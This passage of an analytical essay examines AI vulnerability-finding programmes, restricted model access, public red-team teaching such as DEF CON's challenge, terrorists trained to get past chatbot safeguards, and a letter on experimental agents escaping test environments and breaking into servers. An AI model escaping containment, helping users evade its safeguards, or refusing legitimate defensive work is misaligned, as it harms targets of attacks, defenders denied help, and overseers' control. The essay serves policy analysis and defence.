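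VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. Garrity calls it a "staggering failure" that Anthropic had 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes. The comparison is unfair because maintainers can't fix flaws that haven't been reported to them. The 217 comes from Anthropic's detailed ledger, while its dashboard lists 629 patches, and Garrity has not been able to reconcile the two. Even 629 is small, though, and a company asking for trust should be able to make its own records agree.

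Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 registered flaws he traced to Anthropic, and he thinks this undermines the claim that the flaws were dangerous. But attackers would have used few of them either if the flaws had never been much use or if defenders had repaired them before attackers learned of them, so the low number doesn't show whether the flaws were dangerous.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 covered by his November account, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were of low severity, and, according to VulnCheck, nine were still awaiting assessment. Curl is one well-tested program and can't represent 680 projects, but a volunteer who has to reject 19 reports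 has less time for the real ones.

### Is the head start long enough?

The argument for giving defenders a model first is that attackers and defenders can use the same tool to search the same software. If defenders have it some months earlier, they can find and repair the flaws that attackers would have found. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says defenders have "a narrowing window to prepare". The gain depends on how many flaws they repair before attackers get the model.

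On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The number of known patches rose by 532 in the roughly 23 weeks between the two dates in the table, or about 23 a week. At that rate, a head start of 6 to 12 months would allow time for about 600 to 1,200 patches. That is 12% to 23% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November, and it had many more unreported.

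The situation is probably better than that, because some of those reports are wrong or trivial and maintainers can fix the worst flaws first. Fixing a fifth of the reported flaws may therefore remove much more than a fifth of the danger. But that requires someone to identify the worst flaws, and Claude and the maintainers often disagree about which those are.

Open-source software is also the hardest case. Mozilla repaired its 271 flaws because it owns the code and pays programmers to maintain it. Anthropic says that within three weeks of its release of a separate scanning product, companies had used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own code. Glasswing's head start is therefore most useful to organisations with staff who can fix flaws immediately. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, and a longer head start would achieve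 fairly little for them without more people to do the repairs.

Grants can pay for some of that labour. The Atlantic Council notes that in March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from seven organisations, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to help maintainers sort and repair flaws. Anthropic also says it is moving its support from finding flaws towards fixing them, and many partners use Mythos Preview to write patches. But system owners still have to install them. In IT Brew's *Anthropic's Glasswing spreads its wings*, Jessica Ji of Georgetown's CSET says patching is "really, really difficult" for many providers of critical infrastructure.

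The window is also hard to measure. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after saying that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of models with such skills. By 26 June, less than three months after Glasswing began, OpenAI had a model that the government wanted to restrict. Defenders need to know when criminals will be able to use such a model without effective safeguards. That could happen because a developer publishes the weights, someone steals them, or the safeguards on a public model are easy to defeat, and nobody can reliably predict the date of any of these.

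Even a short head start is useful, because a few months let Mozilla and others repair flaws that would still have existed when the next model arrived. The low repair figures suggest that developers should hire people to write patches before they search for another 10,000 flaws.

### Who gets left out

Anthropic says "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Even if that meant only 200,000, Glasswing's 200 members would be 0.1% of them.

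Many organisations that aren't partners still benefit indirectly, because they run software that partners repair. But partners such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation won't check the voucher program a small shop's contractor wrote. Once attackers have a cheap and capable model, they can search thousands of such programs for weaknesses, and the shop will have had no head start. Ji calls it "a huge, open question" how much Glasswing will help organisations with fewer resources.

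One answer is to let security companies use restricted models for their clients. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI began a scheme that lets approved vendors build a model with fewer restrictions into the services they sell. A shop that can afford a vendor could then buy protection without being vetted itself. OpenAI also offers subsidised access to non-profits, maintainers and providers of critical infrastructure, according to its *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, but doesn't guarantee that an applicant will get it.

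Ji also asks whether AI companies should decide who joins such partnerships and on what terms. Schneier made a similar complaint in 2001, when CERT/CC told paying subscribers about flaws before everyone else. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told reporters that "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). But his company had just limited its most permissive model to vetted organisations, which requires someone to choose who gets access.

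*OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. A government can consider the public interest and doesn't sell a competing product, but it may favour its own country's firms or its political allies. Neither companies nor officials have published a way for a rejected defender to appeal to somebody independent.

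### Researchers turned away

Developers can also release a model to everyone but block dangerous uses, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This reaches more people, but the safeguards have to distinguish defenders from attackers, and the two often ask for the same thing. Someone testing a bank's website with permission needs to know how to break into it, as a thief would.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) says that OpenAI's ordinary models block most cybersecurity requests. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Some of OpenAI's partners had complained in the spring that models often refused legitimate questions that an attacker might also ask. These reports don't count the refusals, so people outside the companies can't tell how much defensive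 work the filters stop.

When OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February, it acknowledged that its safeguards might affect security professionals while it adjusted them (OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*). The programme loosens the filters for people who prove who they are. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and some organisations got models with fewer restrictions. In April OpenAI added more tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model trained for security work. In August it introduced two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, together with GPT-5.6-Cyber. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) describes the newest model in the series, GPT-6 Cyber, as built for finding and patching flaws, with stricter protection against misuse.

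Anthropic's equivalent is its Cyber Verification Program, which lets approved professionals use its models without certain safeguards. Both companies are trying to judge the person as well as the request. This makes sense because the text of a request often doesn't show whether the user has permission to attack a system.

Giving chosen defenders access first also makes researchers' work depend on an account status that a company can change overnight. In August 2026, five researchers told TechCrunch that OpenAI had withdrawn their trusted access, according to SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*. OpenAI announced a pause in some of its training the same week, so it was easy to suspect a deliberate clampdown.

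OpenAI confirms the withdrawal on its help pages but gives a different reason. It says it corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts. It apologizes and says, "This was our error". On its forum, OpenAI said a "limited set" of users would need to verify themselves again. It gave no number, and the five who spoke to TechCrunch may be only a small part of the total.

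Verifying again didn't restore everyone's access. In the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), one user wrote that they had held approved access for more than a month, lost it through the fault, and then failed the new check. According to the user, OpenAI's support staff said they could neither restore the earlier approval nor change the new result. The first approval may have been the mistake, but the user had no way to find out. Either way, a researcher halfway through examining a flaw would have had to stop.

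Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI was punishing anyone or had changed its policy. The episode still shows why restricted access needs ordinary protections, such as notice before a company withdraws it, a reason, and a person who can correct a mistake. An organisation that relies on a restricted model for urgent work would also be wise to keep a second tool available.

### A tool and a fact

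Withholding a model resembles keeping a flaw secret, but the differences affect how long the restriction should last and who should be exempt.

An embargo on a software flaw has a natural end, because the flaw stops being dangerous once everyone has patched it. Restrictions on a model that finds flaws have no such end, since the model can be pointed at new software every day and no patch makes it safe. A developer can delay wider release until the model's safeguards are good enough, until rivals release something similar, or until important software is in better shape. These could be years apart, and none has a date that outsiders can hold the developer to. Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline works partly because anyone can tell when it has passed. A developer could similarly promise to review its restriction every three months and publish the reasons for continuing it.

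A developer that gives 200 organisations access to a model on its own servers can later withdraw that access, whereas organisations that learn how a flaw works keep that knowledge. The developer can therefore start with a fairly large group of defenders and remove those who misuse the model. Publishing the weights would give up that control.

Withholding a model also leaves outsiders in a different position from withholding a flaw. A business that doesn't know about a flaw in its software can't protect itself from it, but one that can't use Mythos can still know that such a model exists, and can install patches faster, switch off programs it doesn't need and require a second step at login. The announcement of Glasswing was itself a general warning. Keeping the model from most people is therefore easier to justify than hiding what it can do, and a developer that restricts a model should share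 its test results generously.

But each search with the model adds to a list of unrepaired flaws, and Anthropic now holds thousands that the software's maintainers have not heard about. Somebody who stole that list wouldn't need the model. The usual case for coordinated disclosure, including the need for a deadline, applies to every flaw on it. If Anthropic finds flaws faster than it can check and report them, searching more slowly would do defenders little harm and leave less for a thief to take.

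## Does public teaching reach defenders and change what they do?

The shop with the voucher assistant is unlikely to get a restricted model such as Mythos, but its programmers can read a free list of common AI weaknesses. Supporters of public teaching expect this to make the shop safer. The programmers would first have to find the list, understand it, and change the assistant in a way that stops dishonest customers, but people who run courses and contests mostly count attendance.

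Studies of security teaching rarely count attacks prevented, with good reason, because the effect of a single course can be too small to detect. Suppose 200 programmers from 200 firms take a free course on prompt injection. A month later, 150 of them can explain the problem correctly, and 40 have changed their systems so that a person approves every payment. If each firm had a 10% chance of a costly attack in a year, and the change halves that chance, the expected number of attacks falls from 20 a year to 18. But the yearly total would typically vary by about four through chance alone, so nobody would notice the improvement. The most useful measure of a single course is probably whether people changed their systems.

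### Lists, catalogues and exercises

Volunteers write OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications, which first appeared in 2023. Each entry explains a risk, gives examples and suggests ways to reduce it. The shop's programmers could start with prompt injection and then read the entry about models that have too much power to act, which fits fairly well with an assistant that issues vouchers unsupervised. The contributors rank the risks more by judgement than by counts of attacks.

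MITRE ATLAS is a free catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems. It groups them by what the attacker wants to achieve at each stage, and includes possible defences and case studies. A security team can use it to plan a test, or to describe an incident in terms that other firms will recognise. It suits a company with a full-time security specialist, which the shop doesn't have. Anyone can read either resource without registering, so it is hard to find out who has read them and what those readers did next.

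University courses and online contests often let participants attack a practice system, for example by trying to get a secret out of a protected chatbot. A teacher can at least test students before and after the course. Contest organisers know less about what participants learn, because many people who register never solve a challenge.

### DEF CON 31

The best-documented attempt to teach the public by letting people attack AI models took place in August 2023 at DEF CON 31, the hacker conference in Las Vegas. Humane Intelligence, SeedAI and AI Village ran it with White House support. TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities* reports that each participant had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model from one of eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. There were 21 kinds of challenge, such as getting a model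 to make discriminatory statements or give away credit card details.

According to CyberScoop, the companies were struggling to test their models at this scale themselves and to recruit diverse testers. The event helped with both. The organisers' press release on Business Wire, *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, counts 220 community college students and others from groups that usually get new technology late. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, give the totals.

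| | Number |
|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 |
| Conversations with the models | 17,469 |
| Messages | 164,208 |
| Findings submitted | 6,384 |
| Findings accepted | 2,702 |

Judges accepted about 42% of the submissions, an average of 1.2 per participant, so it seems that quite a few people found a real fault in under an hour. That doesn't mean they learned to prevent one. Fifty minutes is too short to learn how to build a shop assistant that stays safe when someone misleads it.

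ITPro Today reports that the models kept to their own rules fairly well but were easily made to state falsehoods. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of the organisers' final report, which found that the most successful approaches were hard to tell apart from normal use. Someone who confidently states a mistaken belief may get a chatbot to agree without meaning to trick it. Teaching this helps ordinary users and gives criminals almost no help.

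It is much less clear what developers did with the 2,702 findings. The summary suggests that companies could use the conversations to measure things like how often a model refuses, but it mentions no fix that anyone made as a result. The data were awkward to use because the answers weren't labelled with the company whose model had produced them. Some companies had also entered research models with little safety training, and others complete products with extra layers of protection. AI Village, one of the organisers, later wrote in *Generative Red Team 3* that the first two events were great for getting more people involved but produced findings in formats that vendors struggled to use at scale.

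Developers may have made changes without announcing them. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), which examined DEF CON and five exercises run by AI companies, notes that industry teams don't disclose all their methods. So an outsider can't easily tell whether a finding from a contest changed a later version of a model.

The second event, in August 2024, was smaller and left a clearer record. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers examined OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Staff from OLMo's safety programme sat on a panel that paid people who showed that the documentation needed more information about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. The panel also decided what to change in the documentation, so findings from the public led fairly directly to a decision by the developer. This was a modest change in practice, because a better description helps a buyer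 decide whether to use the model but doesn't make it harder to misuse. A non-profit that volunteers for such an event is also probably more receptive than most companies.

CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* called the second event's emphasis on process and rigour a step in the right direction, but still raised the question of how companies were making sure that this kind of testing prevents harm. For the third event, the organisers planned to have people attack the tests that developers use to show that a model behaves as described. Vendors should find a flaw in such a test easier to act on than thousands of chat logs, because they can correct the test's data and code and run it again.

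### What practitioners knew

People who built AI systems needed teaching in 2020. That year, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Microsoft, MITRE and others published the first version of ATLAS a few months later, partly in response. The interviews took place two years before ChatGPT, so the figure describes what practitioners lacked before public teaching about chatbots began.

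More recent evidence covers a narrower group. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 people in China who attack generative AI models for a living or work closely with those who do. More than half had been doing this for less than a year, and the most experienced had four years, which isn't surprising because the job is new. An ordinary programmer who adds a chatbot to a website has presumably spent even less time on the subject than these specialists.

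People can also learn the wrong thing. David C noticed that some security professionals confuse prompt injection with SQL injection. Asking them in a questionnaire only whether they had heard of prompt injection would not reveal this confusion. It would be better to ask what they would change in the shop's assistant.

Sometimes defenders know about a weakness and don't fix it. Piao and colleagues recall that a group of academics told several companies about a weakness in their commercial language products. The academics got little response, and most of the companies hadn't fixed the weakness by the time the academics published. Once the report had reached the right person, these companies needed a reason to spend money on a repair more than they needed teaching, which is why Schneier put so much weight on publicity.

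### Are the courses about the right attacks?

Teaching also does little good if it prepares people for attacks that hardly anyone carries out. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2022), Apruzzese and colleagues argue that machine learning research has had this problem. A gradient shows how a tiny change to each part of an input, such as each pixel in a picture, would alter the model's answer. Many research papers use it to find the smallest change that fools a model. They looked at real cases and found that attackers mostly used simple tricks instead, so security staff had given little priority to the defences that researchers were inventing.

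Piao and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared AI vendors' disclosure policies with 320 publicly recorded incidents and with papers from the main security conferences. The policies and papers mostly dealt with technical weaknesses, while most incidents involved a system producing harmful or false content. The vendors also clarified their policies after the issues had already appeared in research and incidents.

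I would expect some of this gap even if researchers had chosen their subjects perfectly. Journalists, users and researchers submit the incidents, and they can all see a chatbot's offensive answer, but perhaps only the company can see that someone stole its data. The database also covers discrimination and misinformation, where there may be no attacker. So the comparison is decent evidence that courses should cover harmful content, but weak evidence that technical attacks are rare.

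The two studies suggest that the shop's programmers should learn fairly routine defences. These are restricting what the assistant may do, keeping a person in charge of payments, repairing ordinary software flaws, and noticing when one customer keeps attempting attacks. Someone who designs filters for a large developer also needs to learn the research methods. An attack that only a specialist can carry out today can become usable by others once somebody turns it into a tool, as happened with the password-breaking programs of the 1990s.

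### Does practice at attacking make a better defender?

Security teachers often say that people defend a system better once they have broken one. This is plausible, because a programmer who has tricked a practice assistant in ten minutes will be less inclined to trust an instruction telling it to ignore tricks. But attacking is also more fun than setting permissions, so students may become good at attacking and still lack the patience to set permissions.

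Totals from DEF CON can't show whether public teaching changes what defenders do, because they don't compare participants with similar people who didn't attend. The participants chose to come, and many would have been more interested in security than their colleagues even if they had stayed away. The careers that Bugtraq launched have the same problem as evidence, since those hackers were largely teaching themselves before anyone set out to teach them.

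A university or a large employer could run a fair test by randomly assigning programmers to spend a day either attacking practice assistants or studying defences. Three months later, each programmer would build a small assistant, and testers who didn't know which course the programmer had taken would try to break into it. If half of the assistants would withstand these attacks after the defence course and 65% after the attack course, the test would need about 170 people in each group, or 340 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. DEF CON 31 attracted more than six times that total in a weekend, so recruiting enough people should be feasible. It would be harder to get them to return three months later and to persuade employers to count a day of attacking practice assistants as work.

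Such a test should also measure how good each group became at attacking. If the attack course made people slightly better at defending and far better at attacking, that would matter for a course open to anyone, but much less for one a bank gives its own staff.

### Boko Haram's training sessions

Attackers also hold classes. On 10 July 2026 the University of Cambridge published research by Antonia Juelich on Boko Haram, the jihadist group in northeast Nigeria. In 57 interviews, 27 former members described both main factions using chatbots for weapons, explosives and planning. Most earlier evidence about terrorists and AI concerned propaganda and recruitment, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives a detailed account of the research.

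Foreign operatives, including some linked to Islamic State, trained selected Boko Haram commanders in person between 2023 and 2025. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) reports a former commander's account of one session, where dozens of members sat around a big screen while outsiders they called "the white guys" showed them how to use chatbots. Another session reportedly gathered 30 to 50 leaders and chosen fighters. The trainers brought laptops, set up accounts, and explained how to get past safeguards. They also stayed in touch so that students could ask for help when a chatbot refused a request.

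Both factions then set up units to question chatbots and pass the advice to commanders. According to Enikos.gr's *«Ρώτα το Grok»*, which relays Al Jazeera's reporting, a former commander described one unit of 23 people in a solar-powered workplace. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools and had to send their questions up the chain of command.

These accounts come from former members' memories, mostly of 2023 and 2024, and only about ten of the 27 mentioned AI in connection with explosives. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or check whether the same methods would work against the latest safeguards, and she doesn't claim that any attack happened only because of AI. Former members did describe practical gains, including stronger explosives and better use of small units.

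Even so, this account contains more about changed practice than anything the DEF CON organisers published. The trainers picked students with the authority to change how the group worked, gave them equipment, and answered questions for months. The group then built a permanent team around the skill. Public courses for defenders usually leave out this kind of selection and support, and a small organisation using a free list on a website gets none of it.

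### Did the trainers learn from public material?

The available accounts of the study don't show where the trainers learned their methods, so the case doesn't prove that published jailbreaks helped Boko Haram. The trainers could have used public jailbreaks, since simple public techniques still worked on some leading models in 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave use the case only to argue that jailbreak reporting urgently needs fixing.

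But the trainers had other ways to learn. The DEF CON results suggest that in 2023 a patient person could get quite far by trial and error. Extremists also teach each other. Two researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats, saw supporters of extremist groups swapping prompts, working out together how to get the answers they wanted, and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, according to the German broadcaster DW. Researchers from another organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, got into a technical forum for Islamic State supporters and found discussions about avoiding safeguards, Enikos.gr reports. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI is spreading between armed groups by the same routes as weapons skills and drone knowledge.

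I agree with people who favour openness that these networks would probably carry on if every university course closed, but I think that answers only part of the objection. Shevlane and Dafoe worried about attackers who can follow a publication but couldn't have produced it, and a trainer may be one of them. If a trainer reads one detailed post and teaches 50 commanders who would never have found it, the post has reached 51 people. Anyone deciding whether to publish exact text should therefore count the possible students as well as the readers. By contrast, a trainer could do almost nothing with a lesson on why payments need human approval.

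Developers who identify accounts that belonged to such a group may be able to find out more by checking whether the users typed text that also appeared in public, and which came first. A match would not prove where a trainer found the text, but finding no matches across many accounts would suggest that public jailbreaks mattered little.

Juelich wants companies to test their safeguards against trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep trying. When a chatbot refused, Boko Haram's users moved to another account or asked their trainers, so a test that counts only one person's single attempts would overstate the safeguard's strength.

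### Learning from escaped models

Courses can cover real failures only if someone records them. On 13 October 2026, scientists published an open letter asking for a record of containment failures, in which an AI model gets out of the isolated environment where its developer is testing it. The news agency dpa-AFX counted 463 signatories from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* gives more than 200, probably from an earlier count, since people kept signing.

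The worst of the incidents behind the letter happened in July, when more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents got out of their test environments and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Anthropic, Google and Meta reported incidents of their own. The scientists want developers to cut off access to outside networks for models that can carry out cyberattacks until there are safer ways to provide it. They also want an international body to set standards for containment. Companies would report every security incident involving a containment failure to this body, which would eventually make the incident public.

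They give two reasons for this last request, learning and accountability. On learning, they argue that each developer sees only its own failures. A report that explains which barrier failed, how long the staff took to notice and what they changed would let another developer check its own barriers, even if it left out the commands the model used. Teachers would also get real cases to use instead of attacks invented for a paper.

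However, the letter suggests that a lack of knowledge was not always the problem. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports that the letter describes some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". Courses already teach standard practices. The news site Infobae cites a Spanish report that OpenAI employees had warned management about dangerous behaviour by its agents, and that the company carried on to avoid delaying its commercial plans. I can't tell from a second-hand report how specific the warnings were. If the report is accurate, the people running those experiments didn't need more teaching, and accountability is a better argument than education for publishing what happened.

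Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign. Infobae reports that he attributes the incidents to engineering failures and doesn't think they point to a risk to human existence. His view is a reason to doubt some of the alarm, but hardly a reason to keep the incidents secret. Engineers in other fields learn a good deal from published failures, and if the causes here were ordinary mistakes, other teams can avoid them more easily than if they were mysterious.

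A public record would also help measure whether incidents become rarer, which a single course can't do. The record would need to include how much testing took place. If reports rose from 10 a year to 20 while tests rose from 1,000 to 4,000, the rate would have fallen from 1% to 0.5%, but newspapers would say that failures had doubled. Better reporting can also raise the total, because companies start to count incidents they used to ignore.

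The letter has no legal force. Infobae notes that it doesn't say who would run or pay for the international body, or how anyone would make companies report. The word "eventually" is also too vague, because without a deadline companies could keep putting off publication, as software vendors did before 2000.
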